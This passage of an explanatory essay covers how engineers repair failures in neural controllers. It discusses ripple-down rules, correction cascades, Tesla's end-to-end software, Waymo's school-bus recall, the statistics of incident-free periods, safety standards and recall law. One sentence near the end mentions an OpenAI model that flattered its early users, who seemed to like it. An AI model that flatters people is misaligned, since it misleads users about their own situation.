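Wright cites an estimate by DEC that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, so much of the work on its rules probably came from new and altered products rather than from errors in the rules. Override rules around a neural controller would need as much maintenance only if the controller's surroundings changed as quickly.

### Rules that apply only as exceptions

Rules can need constant changes even when their subject is stable. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites a report by the computer scientist Paul Compton about an expert system that always needed one more essential change. Compton and his colleagues had spent years maintaining Garvan ES1, a program that added clinical comments to laboratory reports, and noticed that medical experts could not explain how they reached a conclusion. Compton writes in *Ripple Down Rules*, summarising a 1990 paper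 with Jansen, that experts instead justify a conclusion in a particular context.

Compton's method, ripple-down rules, therefore keeps each rule in the context that prompted it. When the system makes a mistake, an expert gives the right answer and picks a feature that distinguishes the new case from the one behind the faulty rule. The system adds a rule that applies only as an exception to the faulty one. It also stores the new case, called a cornerstone case, to test later additions. In the purest versions, nobody edits or deletes a rule.

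Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, illustrates the method with animals. The system first meets a frog, which croaks, and then a leopard, which growls and has black spots. The expert writes a rule for each:

- Rule 1: if the animal croaks, it is a frog.
- Rule 2, which the system tries only if rule 1 does not hold: if the animal has black spots, it is a leopard.

Next comes a toad, which croaks and has black spots and short back legs. Rule 1 holds, so the system answers "frog". The expert corrects this to "toad" and compares the animal with the stored frog, which had neither black spots nor short back legs. Either feature will do. Suppose the expert chooses the spots:

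- Rule 3, which the system tries only if rule 1 holds: if the animal has black spots, it is a toad.

Rules 2 and 3 have the same condition but give different answers. In an ordinary list they would conflict, and the result could depend on their order. Here they cannot both apply, because the system reaches rule 3 only for animals that croak and rule 2 only for animals that do not. The expert can add rule 3 without knowing that rule 2 exists.

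Adding a rule can still cause regressions. Suppose the system had already classified many frogs with black spots correctly. Nobody needed to add a rule for them, so the system did not store them. After rule 3, it would classify them all as toads until an expert noticed and added an exception to the exception. The expert could have avoided this by choosing short back legs as the rule's condition, but had no spotted frog to compare. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues therefore claim only that a new rule preserves the system's answers on the stored cases.

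Kang, Preston and Compton's *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* describes a later version that compares each new rule with more of the stored cases. The expert first picks a feature that distinguishes the new case from one stored case. The system then searches for other stored cases that would wrongly satisfy the rule and prompts the expert for more features until no such cases remain. Experts usually wrote a precise enough rule after seeing two or three stored cases, although the process could have become slow as cases accumulated.

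### PEIRS and its successors

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. It started with about 200 rules and grew to about 2,000 while in use. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a trainee pathologist built the rules. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 daily reports, and its developers put its accuracy at 95%. It went out of use because the hospital's new information system could not exchange data with it, not because the rules had become unmanageable.

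Members of the PEIRS group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose customers have built more than 800 sets of rules, the largest with about 16,000 rules. A pathologist typically takes a minute or two to add a rule, and Richards reports that this time does not increase with the number of rules. Records for one set of 3,000 rules show that pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each of the next seven, for a total of at most about 98 hours, or two minutes per rule.

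These figures come mainly from people involved in the method, and Compton has a small shareholding in the company. The figures also leave out part of the work, because pathologists have already found the mistake and know which feature of the case matters by the time they start to add a rule. An engineer investigating a robotaxi incident may need weeks to get that far.

XCON and PEIRS had such different tasks that comparing them is not a fair test of two ways to organise rules. XCON had to configure a whole computer, in which each choice affected others, while PEIRS chose a single comment for each report. Compton and colleagues accept that ripple-down rules are harder to apply to tasks like XCON's. They say a major source of maintenance problems is the repeated cycle in which rules act on other rules' conclusions.

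More direct evidence comes from nested ripple-down rules, a variant in which one group of rules can use another group's conclusion as a condition. According to Richards, the variant's developers found that changing a single concept could make the rest of the rules inconsistent. The number of rules therefore seems to matter less than how much each one depends on the others' results. Override rules around a controller have some of this dependence even if they never refer to each other, because one rule's action changes the state that the other rules are applied to next.

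### Who notices the mistakes

PEIRS also had a pathologist to check its comments. It produced about 100 a day with 95% accuracy, so the pathologist had about five wrong ones to catch. Most controllers cannot have this safeguard, because a controller such as Sage acts far too quickly for anyone to approve each choice first.

Compton and colleagues tried to reduce the need for checking by having the program flag unusual cases. For each sequence of rules, the program records the values it has seen for every feature. If a sequence has applied only to patients aged 20 to 60 and now applies to someone aged 75, the program prompts an expert to check the answer. If the expert accepts it, the program extends the range to include 75.

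When researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system in an experiment, these warnings caught every error but were unnecessary in about 40% of cases. In larger tests that used another program in place of the expert, the warnings caught many errors but not all. One weakness is that the program checks each feature separately. A patient's age and hormone level may each be within the usual range even if that combination has never occurred before.

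People's corrections can still be more efficient than learning from examples when examples are scarce. Menzies describes a comparison on 9,514 cases from Garvan ES1, with 8,000 for training and the rest for testing. A person added ripple-down rules to correct the system's mistakes, while the algorithm ID3 learned a decision tree from the same cases. With a few hundred cases, the hand-written rules made far fewer errors. The two methods performed equally well only after about 5,000 cases.

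IBM researchers found another advantage of ripple-down rules when correcting Indian street addresses. The rules and two learning methods worked about equally well in the region that supplied the training data, but the rules worked much better across the rest of India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests that the rules reflected people's understanding of what an address should look like. Failures found in use are often few and come from unfamiliar situations, so both advantages favour hand-written corrections. However, the learning methods were much simpler than modern neural networks.

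### Corrections that depend on a network's mistakes

Engineers could organise override rules around a neural network in the same way. The network's choice would be the default, and each override would be an exception to it or to an earlier override. But the default in a ripple-down system never changes, whereas engineers may retrain a network many times. Each retraining can affect every rule written to correct the network's old mistakes.

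Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). When a model almost suits a new task, engineers may add a second model that learns a small correction to the first one's output, then a third that corrects the second. The paper calls this a correction cascade. It can lead to what the paper calls an improvement deadlock, in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse. The system keeps running, unlike in a deadlock between scenarios.

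For example, suppose a network overestimates the distance to obstacles by 2 metres, and engineers add a rule that subtracts 2 metres. When a car is 10 metres ahead, the network estimates 12 and the rule corrects this to 10. Later, another team retrains the network so that it correctly estimates 10. The rule now changes this to 8, and the vehicle brakes too early. If the network had originally underestimated distances, the outdated rule would make the vehicle brake too late.

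Waymo's school-bus fault was similar, since a change in the system's predictions made an older feature harmful. DeepRM's rule against choosing empty slots does not have this weakness. It remains correct however well the network performs, because it depends on the state of the queue and not on the size of a past error.

Sculley and colleagues suggest either training the first model to make the corrections itself, with extra inputs that distinguish the cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model. They base this advice on engineering experience and did not measure how often cascades of corrections cause failures.

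Driving software has many places where such dependencies can form. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models in Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Peng, Yang and colleagues examined Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They traced how its many neural networks feed their results to each other and to hand-written code, and found that the system generally lacked adequate tests. A developer who retrains one network may therefore have no test that shows which assumptions in the hand-written code no longer hold. The study describes the software's structure but does not show how many failures it caused.

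### Replacing the rules with training

Tesla removed most of this code. In August 2023, its chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated a new version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a single neural network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips. This approach is called end-to-end training because the network learns the whole path from camera images to driving commands.

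The argument for using a neural network instead is that hand-written rules cover only situations somebody thought of and become harder to reconcile as they multiply. A network can learn habits from good drivers that nobody has managed to put into words, and more video can improve its behaviour in many situations at once. The comparison with ID3 somewhat supports this argument, because learning caught up with hand-written rules once it had enough examples, and Tesla has far more than 5,000.

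The record since then is mixed. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in each car. That October, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations while the software was in use, including cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. The older software had also broken traffic rules, and in February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars partly because they could go straight from a turn-only lane. The number of reports isn't enough to establish which version was safer without knowing how many miles each one drove.

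Critics reply that a learned system has no place to insert a single correction. When regulators objected in early 2022 to a feature in Tesla's older software that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs, Tesla switched it off with an update. In the 2023 demonstration, Musk had to take over when the car began to drive through a red light. The network had no red-light rule to edit, and Musk proposed training it on more video of traffic lights, which could also change its other behaviour.

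Engineers can still add rules to an end-to-end driving network by limiting its final steering and acceleration commands, as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did with five traffic rules. But a rule that stops the car at a red light requires a signal that the light is red. If the network does not output this separately, engineers have to add and maintain another detector, which brings back some of the code that end-to-end training was meant to remove.

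## Engineering practice for safety-relevant controllers

A controller is safety-relevant if its mistakes can hurt people. When such a controller fails in use, its engineers do much the same work whether they prefer rules or retraining. They must learn of the failure, limit the harm, understand what went wrong, repair the controller and confirm that the repair worked. Each step depends on preparations that are fairly easy to make before release but difficult during an emergency.

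| Step | What to prepare before release |
|---|---|
| Detect the failure | Logs of inputs, outputs and software versions, a definition of a near miss, and a contact for outside reports |
| Contain it | Operating limits that staff can tighten remotely, an earlier version that still runs, a fallback controller, and a named person who may use them |
| Reproduce it | A simulator that can start from a recorded incident |
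| Describe the class | A shared vocabulary for situations, and access to people who know the task |
| Choose the repair | Agreed criteria, and a point in the software where a rule can act |
| Check the repair | Test cases kept from earlier failures and from ordinary operation |
| Release it in stages | The ability to run two versions at once, and limits at which the release stops |
| Measure the result | Counts of how often the system meets the situation, as well as of failures |

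### Detection and containment

A log is of little use unless it includes the network's inputs. Cameras produce too much data to keep, so engineers usually choose triggers that save the seconds around an event, such as hard braking or a request for remote help. Override rules and fallback controllers make good triggers because they take effect only when the network's output is something that somebody considered unacceptable. These near misses are usually far more frequent than injuries, so they reveal a trend sooner.

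Triggers based on hard braking or collisions can miss smooth failures, such as a car rolling gently past a stopped school bus. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the company's monitoring found the event of 22 September 2025, for which the car received no ticket. But NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report, and the Austin school district counted violations with cameras on its buses.

Outside reports can also cast doubt on a company's account of when a fault began. Atlanta's public schools had reported six violations since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo traced its fault to a software release dated 20 August, so any of the six before that date must have had another cause. NPR reports that NHTSA also thought similar incidents had very probably happened before the one on the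 news, because Waymo's cars drove 2 million miles a week. Engineers should therefore search their old logs for the same pattern after a first report.

Containment should start before anyone knows the cause, so it must rely on conditions that are easy to check. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Such a limit needs only a clock, and it works whether the fault lies in the cameras, the predictions or a remote assistant's answers. But it would also take the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. A company may hesitate over that loss of service during an emergency, so it should decide before release which kinds of incident trigger which limits. Waymo has shown that it can act fast, for instance by tightening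 its flood limits within a day.

Going back to an earlier version is quick only if that version still works with the current maps, sensors and other software, so engineers have to keep testing the old version after replacing it. Belter and Głąbowski describe systems in mobile phone networks that handle conflicts between controllers by suppressing some actions, or by restoring the old configuration once performance has dropped. In a vehicle, waiting for performance to drop is dangerous because the first sign of a problem could be a collision.

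### From one incident to a class of failures

Engineers next try to reproduce the failure in a simulator. Replaying the recorded sensor data tests the repaired software only until it makes a different decision from the original. If it brakes earlier, the recording no longer shows what the cameras would have seen, and the simulator has to model how other road users would have responded. A controller that acts partly at random also needs many test runs. In the robot experiment by Sheng and colleagues, over 40% of failures in one task became successes when the researchers reran the unchanged network. If engineers cannot reproduce a failure at all, they cannot tell whether they have repaired it, and the containment should stay in place.

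How engineers describe a class of failures determines what the repair covers and what counts as success. The school-bus incidents can be described in two ways. In the narrow description, the software wrongly concludes that the waiting car is blocking the bus, so the car drives on. The wide description includes any case in which the car passes a school bus whose stop arm is out. Engineers need the narrow description to write the repair and the wide one to judge it. Only the wide description covers the January 2026 incident, in which a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a car past a bus.

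The difference between a narrow and a wide description of a fault may explain part of the dispute over Waymo's fix. The recall covers one software behaviour, which Waymo may well have corrected. In its query of November 2026, NHTSA counts reported incidents of passing a stopped school bus and seeks to identify what caused the later ones. Even if Waymo's correction worked, its cars could still pass stopped school buses for other reasons, and children crossing the road would still be at risk.

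Engineers can find the edges of a class by changing one feature of the incident at a time, such as the bus's lane, the daylight or the traffic behind the car. They also need cases just outside the class, such as a parked school bus with its lights off. Otherwise a repair that stopped the car for every large yellow vehicle would pass all the tests. Whoever writes the repair should see only some of the variants, so the rest remain a fair test.

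Zheng and colleagues propose keeping such descriptions in one collection of requirements, from which engineers derive their tests, proofs and the monitors that run in the vehicle. When a new condition appears in use, the engineers add it to the collection and update everything that depends on it. This would make it harder for a repair team and the people who count incidents to use different definitions of the failure.

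### Choosing a repair

Engineers should base their first-day response on how severe and urgent the failure is. The choice of a lasting repair depends more on whether anyone can state the dangerous condition, whether the system can sense it, and how much correct behaviour the repair might break.

| Criterion | Override rule | Change to the network | Tighter operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and stating the condition | Both necessary | Examples can be enough | A rough substitute will do, such as a time, place or forecast |
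| Severe harm | Suitable if the rule covers the whole class | Rarely enough alone, since most methods give no guarantee | Suitable, because people meet the danger less often |
| Urgency | Often quick to write, slower to check | Usually the slowest | Usually the fastest |
| Risk of regressions | Starts only where the condition holds | Possible on any input | Low, but the system provides less service |

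DeepRM's empty slots are easy to detect and define, so a rule is the obvious choice. Deep water is easy to define but hard to detect, which is a reason to start with operating limits. If people can recognise a bad traffic-light decision but can't define one, retraining on labelled examples is more promising than writing a rule.

A rule's false alarms can matter as much as the failures it prevents. Suppose a fleet has ten dangerous encounters with deep water a year. A proposed rule would prevent nine of them, but it would also stop cars on fast roads 2,000 times a year for harmless puddles. If one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a rear-end collision, the rule causes two collisions a year. A rule that recognised deep water equally well but had 20,000 false alarms would cause 20. Engineers can estimate how often false alarms will occur before release by running the rule on recordings of ordinary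 rain.

Engineers can also use the three kinds of repair in sequence. They might restrict the cars today, add a rule next week and retrain the network over the following months, removing each measure only once they have shown that its successor works. They need to record which failure prompted each rule and which network version it corrects, so that they know which rules to review after the next retraining.

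### Checking the repair and releasing it in stages

The repaired system must first handle the reproduced incident correctly, along with variants that the engineer who made the repair did not see. Engineers then run the saved test cases and, if they have added a rule, search for deadlocks. They should also run the old and new versions on a large sample of ordinary recordings and examine the decisions that differ. A repair for school buses should change few decisions elsewhere, so many differences are a warning even if every test passes.

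Rechecking a whole vehicle after each change may be too expensive. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing a contract for each component that states what its outputs must satisfy and under which conditions. If a new component meets the same contract, engineers need not verify the complete system again. This works only if the contract covers what the outputs mean as well as their format. The new predictions behind Waymo's school-bus fault presumably had the right format. To catch the fault, a contract would have had to state that a car waiting for a stop arm is not blocking the bus.

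A staged release limits the damage if these checks miss something. It also allows a fair comparison between the two versions, because both are on the road in the same weather and traffic, and with the same school timetable. Suppose a random half of the fleet has the repair, and the next five incidents all involve cars without it. If the repair had no effect, each incident would be equally likely to involve either half, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 2^5, or about 3%.

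The drawback is that the other half of the fleet keeps a known fault. That is hard to justify if the fault could kill someone, so engineers may have to limit the comparison to the few days that a release takes anyway. Waymo's correction reached its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. Austin's schools reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Whether these count against the fix depends on which software version each car was running at the time, so logs need to record the version.

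### How long a fix must run without an incident

Suppose a fleet has ten incidents of one kind in 40 days, or 0.25 a day, and then none after a fix. If incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate r, the chance of none in t days is e^(−rt). This falls to 5% when rt is about 3, as in the rule of three. At the old rate, that takes 3/0.25 = 12 days, so 12 days without an incident, at equal exposure, are enough to reject the old rate at 95% confidence.

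Twelve days without an incident after a fix are weak evidence that the problem has nearly gone. If the fix had only halved the rate, from 0.25 incidents a day to 0.125, a run of 12 days without an incident would still occur 22% of the time. To support the claim that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, to 0.025 a day, engineers need 3/0.025 = 120 days without an incident.

One incident during the test does not prove that the fix failed, but it makes the test longer. Engineers then calculate the probability of at most one incident in time t at rate r, which is e^(−rt) × (1 + rt). This probability falls to 5% when rt is about 4.74, so it now takes 19 days to reject the old rate and 190 days to support a tenfold reduction.

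The old rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only ten incidents. To allow for this, engineers can calculate how likely it is, if nothing has changed, that all ten would fall in the first 40 days of a period lasting 40 + t days:

(40/(40 + t))^10.

This falls to 5% at t = 14, so the fleet needs 14 days instead of 12. For a tenfold reduction, the same method gives 140 days instead of 120.

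Clustering makes a much larger difference. If all ten incidents happened at two construction sites, engineers have seen only two independent events. With an exponent of 2 instead of 10, the formula gives 139 days just to reject the old rate. Waymo's construction-zone incidents clustered in this way, and the next ones it listed came about three months after the June update. A summer with no listed incidents was therefore much weaker evidence that the update had worked than the number of cars involved in the spring would suggest.

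Managers tend to order a fix after a bad run of incidents, and a quieter period often follows a bad run even if nobody does anything. Engineers should therefore measure the incident rate before the fix over a fixed period, such as the previous two months, instead of from the first incident to the last.

### Restrictions that spoil the test

These calculations assume that the fleet meets the dangerous situation as often after the fix as before. Suppose the cars in the example meet 500 stopped school buses a day, so the old rate is one incident per 2,000 encounters. If the operator also stops driving at school hours on the day it releases the fix, encounters fall by 95%, to 25 a day. The fleet then has only 300 encounters in twelve days. Even if the fix does nothing, the chance of no incident in that time is e^(−300/2,000), or 86%. Rejecting the old rate would take 6,000 encounters, or 240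 days of driving.

Counting encounters corrects the arithmetic, but the remaining encounters may differ in kind. Buses that run outside school hours may be on trips or carrying sports teams, with older children and different traffic, so a fix that works for them may still fail at 7:30 on a school morning.

School holidays also reduce exposure. Waymo said in The Straits Times that it had received no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer, when few school buses run. According to Waymo's recall filing, the corrected release also contained other improvements for school buses, so even a clear drop in violations would reflect the whole release rather than the single correction.

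Engineers can protect people while testing whether a fix works. They can keep the restriction while they test the car on a closed road with a real bus, then lift it in one district with a safety driver in each car. They can also leave an override rule running after they retrain the network and count how often the rule blocks it. If the rule blocked the network 200 times in 6,000 encounters before retraining and 3 times in 6,000 afterwards, the retraining worked fairly well, and engineers could learn this without any car having to pass a bus. The count would still miss any case the rule fails to recognise.

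### Standards for vehicles and aircraft

Several technical standards cover parts of this cycle. They are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

ISO 21448 (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that road vehicles create even when nothing in them has broken. For example, a driving system may work as designed but mistake a painted wall for open road. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, with the aim of shrinking both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. It also requires the developer to watch for new hazards in the field after release, evaluate them and resolve them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components, including their training data and measures during operation. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a provisional document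 that ISO can publish before agreement on a full standard.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe, and attaches measurable indicators to its claims. One claim might be that the cars pass a stopped school bus less than once in 100,000 encounters. If the measured rate is higher, the claim is false and the developer has to deal with the problem, even if nobody was hurt. This makes failures found in use part of the safety argument, although the developer chooses the target rates.

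The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance for aircraft, which, like the Simplex architecture, can switch control to a simpler controller. The standard covers protection within each aircraft, so an operator needs another process to learn from failures across a fleet. That process could use data from each switch.

### Legal duties after release

Manufacturers often need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and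 risks. A plan for an insulin controller might allow retraining on data from more patients if the new version passes specified tests, but it would probably not cover a new kind of rule for an unforeseen failure.

*Article 72* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, their interactions with other AI systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change at the first assessment. This exception resembles the FDA's approach.

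Article 72 has little practical effect in late 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* says it applies to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2026. But the monitoring data must let providers evaluate compliance with technical requirements that start much later. The amending law, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones those requirements to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) mentions delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

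Article 72 also does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to sector-specific laws. The amendments move machinery into the same group, though the Commission must add equivalent monitoring duties to the machinery rules by August 2028. Most high-risk systems already in use when the requirements start will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining an old network might count as such a change, while tightening an operating limit probably would not, so some companies may have a reason to avoid retraining even when it is the more thorough repair.

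US vehicle law has no approval step before release. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting its standards. Under the U.S. Code (2015), the duty to notify owners and repair a defect begins when the manufacturer learns of it and decides in good faith that it affects safety, or when the government decides that a safety defect exists. *49 C.F.R. Part 573* requires the manufacturer to report the defect within five working days of that decision. The time before the decision matters more than those five days. Waymo's safety board decided on the school-bus recall on 2 December 2025, 71 days after the first known event and 15 days after the last car received the correction.

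The manufacturer chooses the remedy, but the U.S. Code requires an adequate repair within a reasonable time. The government can hold a hearing and order further action. The same section bars rental companies from renting out a recalled car until it has the remedy, unless a temporary measure removes the risk. It has no such rule for robotaxi fleets.

NHTSA must publish the percentage of recalled vehicles that have received the remedy. This is a reasonable measure for a faulty part, since replacing the part usually repairs the car. When a fleet receives software remotely, the figure can reach 100% within days whether or not the behaviour stops, as happened with Waymo's school-bus recall. The flood recall also requires eight quarterly reports and three annual ones (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026), but such reports mainly track how many vehicles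 have the remedy.

NHTSA uses recall queries to examine whether a remedy worked. It opened one for Waymo's school-bus correction almost a year after the last car received it. Fixes to software without neural networks can also be ineffective. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a query into a 2024 recall of Ford Maverick trucks because five owners had reported that the rear-view camera image still froze after the update. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo says it welcomes discussion of how recall procedures should treat software that changes over time. One improvement would be to require manufacturers to report failures per encounter before and after each fix.

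| Instrument | Monitoring after release | Approval of changes | Evidence that a fix worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer watches for new hazards in the field | Developer's own process | Developer evaluates the remaining risk |
| UL 4600 | Indicators for claims in the safety case | Developer's own process, with independent assessment | Indicators return to their stated limits |
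| ASTM F3269 | Monitor in each aircraft | Left to aviation authorities | Tests and analysis of the protective functions |
| FDA change control plans | As stated in the plan, alongside general reporting duties | Advance approval of listed changes | Each new version passes tests agreed in advance |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Performance data throughout the system's lifetime | New assessment for substantial, unplanned changes | Data show continued compliance |
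| US vehicle recall law | Defect reports, then progress reports | None in advance | Share of vehicles with the remedy, and sometimes a recall query |

Of these instruments, only the FDA's plans require a manufacturer to agree on tests with a regulator before making the change. Those tests usually take place before the new version reaches patients. None sets a minimum number of encounters without a failure, so a company that wants to know whether its fix reduced failures tenfold has to set that number itself.

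### Learning at the public's expense

A method that learns from failures in use exposes people to those failures. A robotaxi passenger has at least chosen to ride in the car, but a child getting off a school bus nearby has not chosen to be exposed to it. Critics can fairly object that the company gains the knowledge while other people bear much of the risk.

The usual reply is that testing cannot find every fault, but staged release and pre-set limits keep the harm small. Suppose an update contains a fault that would cause 0.25 incidents a day across the whole fleet, and the company needs 40 days after the first incident to contain it. The expected number of further incidents in that time is about ten if every car has the update, but 0.5 if only 5% do. Pre-set limits shorten the 40 days, because a company that has already put in writing that two violations will stop a release does not have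 to debate the matter while it is losing money.

Staged release does much less to prevent the first incident. At 5% of the fleet, this fault would take 80 days on average to appear. There is an 84% chance that it would not appear in the first two weeks, and a company that then moved to a full release would do so without having learned about the fault. If the first incident could be a death, even a limit of one incident is too late. Such dangers need a fallback controller, a shield or narrow operating limits from the beginning, at least where engineers can identify the danger in advance.

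A rollout stage can also miss a failure because the conditions that cause it are absent. Cars will encounter few school buses in July and few floods in a dry city. A limit that depends on a weekly review can also fail, because cars that share software may make the same mistake before the next review, as when seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day. Someone also has to recognise the failure, and the small group of users who first received OpenAI's flattering model seemed to like it.

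Waymo can answer that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, so keeping them off the road would also cause injuries. That argument strongly supports running the service in general, but it is a weak reason to drive near school buses during the weeks when the company knows that its cars sometimes pass them. Limiting service during school bus hours would give up only part of the benefit. In Austin, the school district could ask Waymo to stay away at certain hours, but the company made the decision, and the people exposed to the risk had no say in it.
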